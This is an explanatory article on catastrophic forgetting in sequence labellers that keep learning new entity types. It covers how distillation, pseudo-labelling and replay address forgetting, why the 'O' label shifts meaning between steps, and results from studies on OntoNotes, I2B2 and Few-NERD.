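# Catastrophic forgetting in sequence labellers that keep learning new label types, and how distillation, pseudo-labelling and replay try to contain it

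## Labelling words, and adding new kinds of label over time

Sequence labelling assigns one label to every word in a text. Its most studied form is named entity recognition, which finds names and sorts them into types such as person, location and organisation. Named entity recognition is used in web search, question answering and programs that remove identifying details from patient records. A neural sequence labeller normally learns all its label types in one round of training. Adding another type later is hard because a network trained on something new tends to quickly lose much of what it could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The usual ways of containing it in sequence labellers are distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs; pseudo-labelling, in which the old model fills in labels that the new data lack; and replay, which trains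 again on material from earlier rounds.

### How a sequence labeller works

A sequence labeller splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token one tag. Most research on forgetting uses BIO tags, in which the first token of an entity gets B- plus the entity's type, any later token of the same entity gets I- plus the type, and a token outside every entity gets O. In "Marie Curie worked at the Sorbonne in Paris", "Marie" is B-PER, "Curie" is I-PER, "Sorbonne" is B-ORG, "Paris" is B-LOC, and every other token is O. The B- tag separates adjacent entities of the same type, such as Anna and Peter in "she gave Anna Peter's address".

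A dictionary of names would not be enough, because the right tag depends on the sentence. *Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a large annotated collection of Wikipedia text, gives the example of "London" as the title of an album by the band Jesus Jones, which annotators have to mark as music rather than a city. Labellers therefore start from an encoder, usually BERT, a network that has already learned a lot about language from large amounts of unannotated text. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 in the usual version, that depends on the whole sentence.

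On top of the encoder sits a linear layer, which multiplies those numbers by learned weights to produce one score for each tag. The softmax function then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The tag probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one tag lowers the combined probability of the others. With $n$ label types (the kinds of thing the labeller marks) there are $2n+1$ tags, a B- and an I- for each type plus a single O. Adding $m$ new types is easy, since it takes only $2m$ more outputs, but keeping the labeller accurate on the old types is hard.

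Training works by lowering a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For a sentence $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Balanced Contextual Learning for Incremental Named Entity Recognition*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X|}\sum_{e} Y_{i,e}\,\log \hat{Y}_{i,e}$$

Here $Y_{i,e}$ is 1 if token $i$ is annotated with tag $e$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Y}_{i,e}$ is the model's probability for that tag. Only the annotated tag has a nonzero term, so each token adds the negative natural logarithm of that tag's probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the linear layer to reduce the total. A token with a missing annotation is counted as if O were its correct tag.

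### Why people do not simply retrain

Voice assistants are the standard example. Monaikul, Castellucci and colleagues pointed out in *Continual Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (2021) that assistants such as Siri and Alexa keep gaining functions, which tend to bring new label types. Zheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Distilling Causal Effect from Miscellaneous Other-Class for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2022), give the example of an assistant that starts to play music on request and so has to pick out songs and bands.

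The most direct way to add new types is to revise the annotation guidelines, label the new types throughout the training set, and retrain from scratch. Monaikul and colleagues argue that this is slow and expensive, and that the original data may no longer exist because of storage limits or privacy rules. Even data that survive may contain too few examples of the new type; news stories from 1996, for example, contain no podcast titles.

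Labelling the Few-NERD dataset took 70 annotators an average of 32 hours each, or about 2,240 hours in total. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person, not counting the ten experts who checked the results. Two annotators marked every paragraph independently before an expert settled the final version. Labelling one extra type would be faster, but someone would still have to reread all 188,238 sentences.

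Old training data can also become unavailable. In *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, Heider and Meystre (2024) compared six programs that remove identifying details from medical notes, using four collections of notes. One collection, 1,000 psychiatric notes from a 2016 competition, was once public but is no longer distributed because of privacy concerns. Another, 728 notes from the researchers' own university, was never released because its identifying details are marked but still in place. A hospital that trains a labeller on notes like these could well keep the model after losing access to the data.

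A compromise is to collect fresh text and annotate it for every type, old and new, but this gets harder and more error-prone as the list of types grows. Annotating fresh text for only the new types and updating the existing model on it takes the least work, but makes the model prone to forgetting the old ones.

### The problem, stated exactly

Zhang and colleagues divide the learning into steps, $t = 1, \dots, T$. Each step has its own dataset $\mathcal{D}^t$ and its own set of label types $\mathcal{E}^t$, and no type belongs to two steps. At step $t$ the model trains only on $\mathcal{D}^t$, though the old model $\mathcal{M}^{t-1}$ remains available. The annotations in $\mathcal{D}^t$ cover only the types in $\mathcal{E}^t$, so a token of any earlier or later type is labelled O. The new model $\mathcal{M}^t$ must still assign each token either O or one of the types introduced so far, $\mathcal{E}^{1:t}$.

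Suppose the model learns to label persons in step 1, locations in step 2 and organisations in step 3. The table shows the labels the Curie sentence would carry if it appeared in each step's training data, without the B- and I- prefixes.

| Token | Complete annotation | Training data, step 1 (PER) | Training data, step 2 (LOC) | Training data, step 3 (ORG) | Test data after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
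| Marie | PER | PER | O | O | PER |
| Curie | PER | PER | O | O | PER |
| worked, at, the, in | O | O | O | O | O |
| Sorbonne | ORG | O | O | ORG | O |
| Paris | LOC | O | LOC | O | LOC |

At step 2 the model learns from the training data to label "Marie Curie" as O, which is then marked wrong at test time. The meaning of O changes from step to step, and this causes damage beyond ordinary forgetting. Each sentence usually appears in only one step, so the contradictory labels occur in different sentences.

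Researchers use validation data to decide which version of the model to keep at each step. Zheng and colleagues include only the new types' labels in this data, as they do in the training data but not in the test data, so they choose the model by how well it handles the new types.

### Three kinds of incremental learning

Continual learning means training on data that arrive in stages, and stages can differ in more than one way. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the most widely used classification, which is based on what the model has to work out for itself at test time.

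In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each input belongs to, so it learns a mapping $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from an input and its context to a label. In domain-incremental learning, the possible labels stay the same while the circumstances change, as when a car learns to drive in sunshine and then in snow, and the mapping is $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep arriving, and the model has to choose among all of them without being told which step an input belongs to, so it must learn $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$. For example, a model trained first on cats and dogs and later on cows and horses has to tell a cat from a cow, although the two never appeared in the same round of training.

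Sequence labelling with new label types is class-incremental, meaning the labeller is not told to look only for certain types, such as locations, in a given sentence. Such a restriction would not make sense, because one sentence can contain both old and new types.

The difference greatly affects how hard the problem is. Van de Ven and colleagues divided a standard set of handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another, with no protection against forgetting. When the network knew which pair a test digit came from, it got 84.32% right. When it had to place the digit within its pair without knowing the pair, it got 60.13%. When it had to pick the digit out of all ten, it got 19.89%, roughly the score of a network that recognises only the last two digits. The same network scored above 98% in all three settings when it trained on every pair at once. Elastic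 weight consolidation, a well-known remedy that limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, raised the first score to 99.06% but the last only to 20.64%. Success in the task-incremental setting is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a sequence labeller. The comparison is imperfect because the digits from earlier pairs never came back, whereas new text often still contains entities of the old types, without their labels.

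### Datasets and schedules

Researchers rarely have a real stream of new label types, so they simulate one by splitting an ordinary annotated dataset. Studies commonly use four datasets for this.

| Dataset | Text | Label types | Use in continual-learning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (English part) | Reuters news stories | 4 | All 4 |
| OntoNotes | News, telephone conversations, weblogs and other text | 18 | All 18, or only the 6 most frequent |
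| I2B2 (2014) | Medical records | 23 | The 16 with at least 50 training examples |
| Few-NERD | Wikipedia | 66, in 8 broad groups | One broad group per step |

Researchers commonly divide the sentences among the steps in one of two ways. A random-split test, as used by Monaikul and colleagues, assigns sentences to steps at random and then deletes every label that does not belong to the step. Zheng and colleagues objected that this fills each step with sentences in which every token is labelled O, and introduced the greedy-split test. It assigns each sentence to the step that teaches the rarest label type in it, or the next rarest if that step is full. If all of those steps are full, the sentence goes to a random step that still has room. The choice of split has a large effect on scores.

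The same researchers introduced the notation FG-*a*-PG-*b* for a schedule in which the first step teaches *a* label types and each later step teaches *b* more. On the 18 types of OntoNotes, FG-1-PG-1 means 18 steps of one type each, while FG-8-PG-2 means one step of eight types and then five steps of two. In *Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues use four schedules on both I2B2 and OntoNotes. One teaches a single type at every step, another teaches two, and the remaining two start with eight types and then add either one or two per step. The researchers consider the schedules that start with eight types closer to real use, because a working system would know a fair number of types before anyone extended it. They teach the types in alphabetical order, whereas Monaikul's group averaged over several orders so that no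 type gained from coming early or late.

### Scores and reference points

The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the entities marked by the model that are correct) with recall (the share of the true entities that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* counts a predicted entity in that dataset as correct only if it exactly matches the true one. A model that marks only "Curie" in "Marie Curie" gets no credit. It has produced one wrong entity, which lowers precision, and missed one true entity, which lowers recall.

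With several label types, a single F1 score can be computed in two ways. Suppose a test set holds 90 dates and 10 countries. The model labels 90 spans as dates, 81 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.90, and 10 as countries, 2 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.20. Micro-F1 pools the counts for both types, so 83 correct labels out of 100 predicted and 100 present give 0.83. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, which gives 0.55.

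Real data can be more lopsided than that. The I2B2 training data contains 7,502 dates but only 66 countries, and seven of its 23 types have fewer than ten examples each, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2020). When Zheng and colleagues ran their own method on I2B2 with one new type per step, it scored 62.73 on micro-F1 (out of 100) and 36.26 on macro-F1. The micro-F1 score alone doesn't show how badly the rarer types fared.

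Nearly every result is compared with two reference points. The lower bound is plain fine-tuning, which trains on each step's data with no protection against forgetting. The upper bound is joint training, which uses all the data so far, with every type annotated. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) taught a labeller six OntoNotes types one at a time, using a random split. After the sixth step, plain fine-tuning had a macro-F1 of 23.64, against 90.07 for joint training. The joint figure comes from a different design, which scores whole stretches of text instead of single words, but this explains little of the gap, since the two designs were only about three points apart after step 1.

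Some researchers, including this group, report the score after the last step, while others, including Zheng's group, report the average over all steps. In one run, plain fine-tuning scored 82.46, 56.73, 39.38, 29.5, 28.07 and 23.64 over the six steps, so its average was 43.30, nearly twice its final score.

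## What an update does to label types already learned

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen addition problems that involve a one. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the problems that involve a two. After a single round of practice on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got worse. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections did not prevent this. In a companion experiment with lists of paired items, the network learned both lists without trouble when they were mixed together, so the forgetting came from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in models of recognition memory a year later.

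Researchers call the broader difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a system must be stable enough to keep what it has learned and plastic enough to learn something new. Adding a row to a lookup table leaves the other rows unchanged, but the table has no answer for an input it does not contain. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, which lets it handle inputs it has not seen but also means that training on one thing changes its answers to others.

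### How new data alone move shared weights

Gradient descent trains a network through many small changes to its weights $\theta$. Each change lowers the loss on the current batch of data:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{new}(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{new}$ is the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest. For a small change, the effect on the loss for the old label types is approximately

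$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{old} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{old} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{new}$$

Training on the new data also helps the old types if the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, and harms them if the gradients point in opposite directions. Plain fine-tuning never computes $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{old}$, because the old annotations are gone, so which of these happens is left to chance. The first few updates usually do little harm, because the old loss was near a minimum when training on the old types ended, and its gradient was therefore close to zero. As the weights move further, the old loss rises. Following its gradient downhill would now bring the weights back, but the training loss doesn't include the old loss.

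The output layer shows the mechanism in miniature. Each tag $e$ has its own list of weights $w_e$, and its score for a token is $w_e \cdot h$, where $h$ is the encoder's list of numbers (the features) for that token. With the cross-entropy loss, one token changes the weights of every tag:

$$w_e \leftarrow w_e - \eta\,(p_e - Y_e)\,h$$

Suppose a labeller learned to label persons at step 1 and is now learning locations. Every token in the new data is labelled LOC or O, so $Y_{PER}$ is always 0. Since $p_{PER}$ is always positive, every token moves the PER weights away from that token's features, and no token moves them toward its features.

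Suppose the model gives "Lisbon", annotated LOC, probabilities of 0.30 for O, 0.20 for PER and 0.50 for LOC. The update moves the LOC weights towards the features of "Lisbon" and the O and PER weights away from them, while the encoder stays unchanged. The effect on "Tolstoy", a person in a later sentence, depends on how much the two words' features overlap. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an inner product of 10 between the two feature vectors, both deliberately large, Tolstoy's score falls by 0.2 for PER and 0.3 for O, and rises by 0.5 for LOC. If the scores were 0 for O, 2 for PER and −1 for LOC beforehand, the probability of LOC rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

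Overlap of this kind appears to be usual. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) found that the sentence features of several pre-trained language models, including BERT, all lie in a narrow cone, pointing in much the same direction. If token features behave likewise, pushing away from one word also pushes away, to some extent, from all the others.

Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Sequence Labeling*, point out that the push on an old type grows with the exponential of its score. The tokens that look most like persons therefore damage the PER weights most, and unlabelled persons marked O are the worst. They also counted the errors of a labeller that Monaikul's group had protected with distillation, and found that by the fourth step it still labelled many old entities as the newest type.

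### Damage in the output layer

F1 can drop because the encoder's features have shifted or because the output layer has. Liu and Huang (2023), in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, separated the two by freezing BERT throughout, so that only the output layer could change. One test was event detection, which marks the words that report an event, such as an arrest. The model learned the event types in the MAVEN dataset in five steps. After each step, macro-F1 was between 49 and 58 on the types it had just learned and 0 on all earlier types.

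Their eight-step experiments on Few-NERD show more about the cause by comparing two versions of the task. In one, the model had to find the entities and name their types, so it needed an O label. In the other, it was given the entities and only had to name their types. The table gives micro-F1 after the last step.

| Output layer on top of a frozen BERT | Find and name (with O) | Name only (no O) |
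|---|---|---|
| All output weights keep training | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Old weights frozen, old scores still compete in the softmax | 58.7 | 17.6 |
| Each step's weights trained without the earlier steps' scores | 68.9 | 61.7 |
| Joint training on all types | 72.3 | 73.5 |

The features are identical in every row, so the gap between 15.5 and 72.3 comes entirely from the output layer. Freezing the old weights does little good in the version without O because the new weights can still grow. In a similar naming task on MAVEN, Liu and Huang tracked the scores that the model gave to test examples from the first step. When all the weights kept training, the score of the correct type dipped slightly and then held steady, while the highest score among the newest types rose with every step. Freezing the old weights made that rise steeper.

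The O label seems to limit this growth. Liu and Huang fixed the O score at 0, and the new weights had to produce scores below that on every token that did not belong to a new type. The constant gives weights learned at different times a common reference point. When they trained the O score as well, micro-F1 for event detection on MAVEN fell from 61.6 to 56.5.

Zheng, Qiu and Ma studied drift in a model that learned to sort user requests by intent. The old classes' weight vectors had turned away from the directions in which they originally matched the features. The newest classes' vectors were not longer than the old ones, so length did not explain why the model favoured the newest classes.

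### Damage in the encoder

Monaikul and colleagues ran the opposite test, freezing the old output layer and letting the encoder change. They trained a labeller on one CoNLL-2003 type, then added a separate output layer for a second type. After this step, F1 on the first type fell from 83.77 to 34.95, averaged over several orders of the types. Because the old output layer was frozen, the whole loss came from changes in the encoder's features. These changes probably stem in part from old entities being marked O, which Zheng and colleagues found harmful even when the model could keep all its earlier training data.

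Monaikul's group then repeated the test with the encoder frozen too. Overall macro-F1 after the second step was 57.49, against 56.21 with a free encoder, but the two versions failed in opposite ways. With a free encoder, the new type must have scored about 77.5 to bring the average to 56.21, so the loss was in the first type. With everything old frozen, the first type should have kept most of its 83.77, and if it kept all of it, the new type reached only about 31. The researchers attributed this to the frozen encoder, which could not adapt to the new type. They stopped after the second step and concluded that neither version was usable.

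The encoder may still hold its knowledge of the old type after a fall from 83.77 to 34.95. Its features can shift so that the old output layer misclassifies them, even though a new output layer would classify them well. To test for this, researchers freeze the encoder, train a new linear layer, called a linear probe, on annotated data for the old classes, and measure how well it performs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, the drop in the model's own accuracy on an old task, from deep forgetting, the drop in a probe's accuracy. In the paper's image experiments, networks that started from pre-trained weights showed almost no deep forgetting.

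Zheng, Qiu and Ma trained the language model Pythia on 150 user intents in fifteen steps, with no protection against forgetting. The model's own accuracy ended at 9.26%, but a probe on its features scored 91.08%. A probe on the model before any of the steps scored 91.05%, so pre-training had already supplied features good enough for the task, and the steps neither improved nor degraded them. A high probe score can therefore mean that there was little to forget. On a harder task, naming the relation between two entities, the probe's score rose from 52.18% before the steps to 77.39% after them, so there the model did learn something and retain it.

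Networks without pre-training lose more. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an image classifier from random weights on ten groups of ten classes. Accuracy on the first group fell from 54.8% to zero. Training a new output layer on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%, which the researchers take as evidence that forgetting is mostly a failure to reach stored knowledge. Probes on the first three blocks of layers were as accurate as before or slightly more so, while a probe on the last block fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. The researchers' conclusion is a little strong, because a network trained only on the other ninety classes would also have learned useful edges, textures and shapes, so some of the 41.5% is probably not memory of the first group.

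*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) removes that ambiguity with a stricter design. It studies models fine-tuned on text from an artificial grammar after some of the grammar's rules were deleted. The researchers fitted their probe only on text that followed the remaining rules, so it could not relearn the forgotten material. They then used it to check whether the features still carried the right information where a deleted rule applied. The study distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slow drift of the features.

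Lanzillotta and colleagues offer a theory of why the features last. Once training on new classes has settled, updates change only the directions in feature space that separate the current classes. Whatever remains of an old class lies in the other directions, where its average shrinks only through weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Each update multiplies the average by $(1-\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, common values for image networks, 37% of the average remains after 20,000 updates. With the learning rate of 0.00005 that Monaikul's group used for BERT and a typical decay of 0.01, 99% remains. The theory describes simple gradient descent on image classifiers, so it is only a rough guide to BERT.

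If the encoder's features stay useful, freezing it should work better than Monaikul's experiment suggests. Zheng, Qiu and Ma tested this on BERT by training the encoder briefly on the first step and then freezing it. They also froze each step's output weights after that step. The figures compare their macro-F1 after the last step with that of plain fine-tuning and the best of ten published methods in the same comparison.

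| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Frozen encoder and old output weights | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 4.38 | 66.99 | 58.07 |
| I2B2 | 5.26 | 71.76 | 49.12 |
| Few-NERD | 2.97 | 28.13 | 34.65 |

The difference from Monaikul's result most likely comes from the first step. Here the encoder learned eight types on OntoNotes and I2B2 and six on Few-NERD before it was frozen, whereas Monaikul's encoder learned only one, so its training did not require it to separate, say, places from organisations. The approach reaches its limit on Few-NERD, which has types as fine as "airport" and "hotel". The researchers suggest that BERT may lack features for these types, and a frozen encoder cannot learn new features.

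How much an encoder update degrades performance also depends on which types are involved. In *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension*, Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre (2025) took a French labeller for transcribed speech that knew persons, locations and organisations, and updated it on a small dataset rich in phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and customer codes. Old entities were rare in this dataset but correctly labelled, so the losses did not come from marking them O. F1 on locations fell from 63.11 to 42.24, while persons lost about 8 points and organisations about 5. The researchers attribute the drop on locations to spoken addresses, which contain street numbers and postcodes that look like the new types.

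When they froze the output weights of the three old types and left the encoder and the O weights free, the score for locations recovered to 60.32. Freezing output weights had not protected the old type in Monaikul's experiment. The results may differ because the French data still contained a few correctly labelled old entities, which would have kept the encoder's features in line with the frozen weights. Location features did change much less, with a measure of change in the shape of their distribution falling from 1.01 to 0.22. The model did not learn the new types when the whole encoder was frozen, or when the O weights were frozen along with the other old ones.

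Drift in the features is not harmful in itself. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on sequences of image and cognitive tasks under several protective methods and tracked the features of a fixed set of inputs. The features kept changing, but the coarse arrangement of the classes survived. Tying the features directly to their old values reduced drift, but the networks learned later tasks less well. Penalties on changes to weights or features have the same drawback in sequence labellers.

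### Why new classes are harder than new tasks

A network can fail at class-incremental learning even if it forgets nothing. If it learns PER at step 1 and LOC at step 2, it has no output for LOC during step 1 and sees no tokens labelled PER during step 2, but at test time the scores for the two labels are compared directly.

Suppose step 1 taught PER and ORG and step 2 taught LOC and DATE, ignoring O for now. For "Washington" in "talks in Washington", step 1's weights give PER a score of 6 and ORG 3.8. Step 2's weights might give LOC 5 and DATE 1, or LOC 7 and DATE 3. If step 2's weights are trained on their own, both pairs have the same loss, because the softmax depends only on the difference between LOC and DATE. But when all four scores are compared, the model picks PER with the first pair and LOC with the second.

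Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, express this as a product:

$$P(\text{class}) = P(\text{class} \mid \text{step}) \times P(\text{step})$$

The first factor is the probability of the class once the step is known, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is the probability that the input belongs to that step's classes at all. The scores above give these values:

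| Step 2 scores | P(LOC given step 2) | P(step 2) | P(LOC) | P(PER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC 5, DATE 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| LOC 7, DATE 3 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Because the probabilities multiply, the losses add. In the first row, the total loss for the correct label is 1.40, of which 0.02 comes from choosing the label within its step and 1.38 from choosing the step. Kim and colleagues prove that the total loss is low if and only if both parts are low.

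A network that forgets almost nothing can still fail to recognise which task an input belongs to. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with HAT, a method that reserves parts of a network for each task and so has almost no forgetting. On 100 image classes split into ten tasks, HAT classified 84.0% of test images correctly when it was given the task and 41.1% when it was not. Any image it classified correctly without the task would also be correct with it, so HAT picked the right task for only 49% of the images it could classify within their own task. Kim and colleagues then trained each task with a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so that its part of the network gave low scores to images from outside the task. Accuracy rose to 92.0% with the task given and 63.3% without it, and the share of images matched to the right task rose from 49% to 69%.

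Sequence labellers get some of this training automatically. When step 2's text contains persons marked O, the LOC weights learn to give persons low scores, which a good estimate of the step requires. But the same tokens also train the model to label persons O.

The probability of a class is a sum over all steps of $P(\text{class} \mid \text{step}) \times P(\text{step})$. The sum reduces to a single product only if no input belongs to two classes or two steps. Kim and colleagues allow for a class that appears again later by keeping it in the first task, so if a second dataset also contains dogs, they treat the new pictures as extra training data for that task. This does not work for O, which is part of every step. A person mentioned in the text for step 2 is labelled O, but the model has already learned to label it PER, so the classes are not disjoint and the single product does not apply.

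## Why the 'not an entity' label means something new at each step

Annotators label a word O when it belongs to none of the types they were asked to mark, so the meaning of O depends on the list of types. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Named Entity Recognition without Catastrophic Forgetting*, call the resulting change in meaning the semantic shift of the non-entity type. At any step, O covers true non-entities such as "worked", entities of types the model learned earlier, and entities of types it will learn later. When a labeller learns the 18 types of OntoNotes one at a time, O at step 10 includes entities of nine old types and eight future ones. The test after that step still counts entities of the future types as O but expects the model to label those of the old types.

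### One missing label, worked through

Suppose a labeller with the simplified tags O, PER and LOC learned PER at step 1. At step 2 it trains on the sentence "Marie Curie worked in Paris", where the annotators marked only locations, so "Curie" is labelled O. The old model, frozen after step 1, gives "Curie" a probability of 0.10 for O and 0.90 for PER. The new model is a copy with an extra output for LOC, and it starts at 0.08 for O, 0.72 for PER and 0.20 for LOC.

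The gradient for each tag's score is again the tag's probability minus its target.

| Tag | Probability at the start | Target | Gradient | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.08 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| PER | 0.72 | 0 | +0.72 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| LOC | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of O and lowers the score of PER. The last two columns show what happens when every score moves by its full gradient, a much larger step than real training takes. After two such updates, the model labels "Curie" as O. The probability of LOC rises a little at first, even though its score falls, because the score of PER falls faster.

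With complete annotation, the target would have been PER and the gradients +0.08 for O, −0.28 for PER and +0.20 for LOC. The missing label reverses the direction of the PER update and makes it more than twice as large.

The annotators were right to label "Curie" O, since it is not a location. But the model has only one O output, which means "not a location" during this step's training and must mean "none of the types learned so far" at test time.

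Ordinary image classification does not have this problem. When a classifier trained on cats and dogs is then trained on cows and horses, all its labels are still true, and the classifier should give "dog" a low score for a picture of a cow.

### Separating the label from the forgetting

In their 2025 study of stability and plasticity, Zhang and colleagues scored old and new types separately. The table shows macro-F1 for plain fine-tuning with one new type per step. The old-type and new-type scores are averages over every step after the first, while the last column also includes the first step.

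| Dataset | Old types | New types | All types so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.00 | 74.42 | 40.34 |
| I2B2 | 3.18 | 44.58 | 14.49 |
| OntoNotes | 0.49 | 53.49 | 10.64 |

On CoNLL-2003, the labeller learned each new type reasonably well but found almost no entities of older types. The 40.34 in the last column does not show this because it includes step 1, when there was nothing to forget, and step 2, when the new type made up half of the average.

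These scores cannot show how much of the forgetting the O label causes. The network that van de Ven's group trained on pairs of digits also forgot nearly everything except the last pair, even though none of its training labels were misleading.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to separating the two causes. They taught a labeller the 18 OntoNotes types one per step, as usual, but let it keep all the annotated training data from earlier steps. In one version they also added correct labels for every type learned so far to the current step's text. In the other they added no labels, and the labeller did much worse.

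Storing old sentences does not remove the need for old-type labels in the new ones. Suppose a third of the persons in the stored text are labelled PER, and the other two thirds are labelled O because they appear in parts annotated for some other type. If the features do not distinguish the two groups, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives PER a probability of one third for each person. The model then labels every person O, even though it trains on all the original PER annotations. Every new part that contains unmarked persons lowers the probability further. A real labeller can tell some of the parts apart by topic or style, so its predictions will not follow this calculation exactly.

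### Most words are O anyway

About 89% of the tokens in OntoNotes are O even when all 18 types are annotated, according to Zheng's group. The 18 types share the other 11%, an average of about 0.6% each. If sentences are assigned to steps at random and each step annotates a single type, more than 99% of the tokens in a typical step are labelled O. A labeller that always predicts O would then be right on 99% of tokens and have an F1 of zero.

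The imbalance biases the model towards O. When a token's features do not distinguish between labels, the model minimises its loss by giving each label a probability equal to its share of the data, and nearly all of the data is labelled O. Micro-F1 averaged 58.94 with the greedy split of the sentences and 16.12 with the random one when Zheng and colleagues ran their method on OntoNotes, one type at a time. They concluded that the random parts contained too few entities to learn from.

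The many true O tokens do not dilute the misleading ones, because the size of an update depends on how far the model's probability is from the target. If the model already gives "worked" a probability of 0.99 for O, that token's gradient for the O score is −0.01, while the gradient for "Curie" is −0.92. One unmarked person's name therefore moves the O score as much as 92 words like "worked".

Labellers also mistake true O tokens for entities. In *Learning "O" Helps for Learning More*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022) taught labellers the 66 types of Few-NERD in eleven steps of six and examined the mistakes two of them made partway through. Most were true O tokens labelled as entities, often of old types. This is consistent with the "Curie" example, in which an old entity turns into O, because both labellers had some protection against forgetting and still recognised old types well enough to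 over-predict them. The larger class also produces more mistakes at the same error rate. If nine tokens in ten are O, a 2% error rate on O produces as many mistakes as an 18% rate on entities. Ma's group attribute the confusion to features. Training on old entities marked O brings their features closer to those of real non-entities, so the labeller mistakes each for the other.

### Types that are still to come

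The shift also affects types that the model has not learned yet. During step 1, "Paris" and every other place name in the text were labelled O. Suppose the old model therefore gives "Paris" 0.95 for O and 0.05 for PER, and the new model starts step 2 at 0.76 for O, 0.04 for PER and 0.20 for LOC. The target is now LOC, so the gradients are +0.76, +0.04 and −0.80. The model has to unlearn the O label it learned for place names in step 1.

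In the same step, training on "Paris" moves the O weights away from its features, while training on "Curie" moves them towards its own. As with "Lisbon" and "Tolstoy", some of the rise in the LOC score for "Paris" probably carries over to "Curie", so the model can label an old entity as the newest type instead of O.

Qiu and colleagues named the two kinds of error. E2O, for "entity to O", is an old entity labelled as a non-entity. O2E is a non-entity labelled as a new entity, and despite the name it also includes an old entity labelled as a new one. In their OntoNotes example, the labeller has already learned events and is now learning organisations. Three earlier methods labelled the event "Russian Tu River Region Conference" as an organisation.

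They attribute this bias partly to cross-entropy, which pushes down the old types' scores, and partly to the training data. Old entities are rare in text chosen to teach a new type and are unlabelled there, so the new type dominates most batches. One remedy weakens the push by multiplying the old types' scores by a factor between 0 and 1 inside the loss, and a factor of about 0.5 worked best. They leave the O score unscaled because tokens of the new type must stop being O. The other remedy trains the output layer on a stored average of each old type's features.

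Removing both remedies and leaving only distillation lowered macro-F1 after the last step from 43.88 to 23.22 on I2B2 and from 50.23 to 42.77 on OntoNotes. This is some evidence that over-prediction of new types matters, but ordinary forgetting may explain part of the drop. Stored averages would help against ordinary forgetting too, and removing them alone lowered the I2B2 score to 25.88.

The effect of future types on learning is harder to measure. Ma and colleagues tested each step's new types on data annotated only for those types, so forgetting old types could not lower the score directly. F1 on the new types still fell between the first step and the seventh, from 71.3 to 39.6 for iCaRL, which replays stored examples, and from 72.4 to 42.2 for the distillation method of Monaikul's group. The score stayed fairly stable for a labeller trained on text with both old and new types annotated.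 Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having spent several steps treating the future types as O, along with similar old types, so that it could no longer separate them easily.

That may well be part of it, but the comparison changes more than one thing. The stable labeller also had correct labels for the old types, and it did not have to stay close to an earlier model, a constraint that can hold back new learning.

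Ma's group point out that a new type can also fall inside an old one. If a labeller knows "person" and the next step introduces "director", the new annotation contradicts the old label. Their method does not handle this case, which does not arise in standard tests because the types are kept separate.

### Training on what the annotation allows

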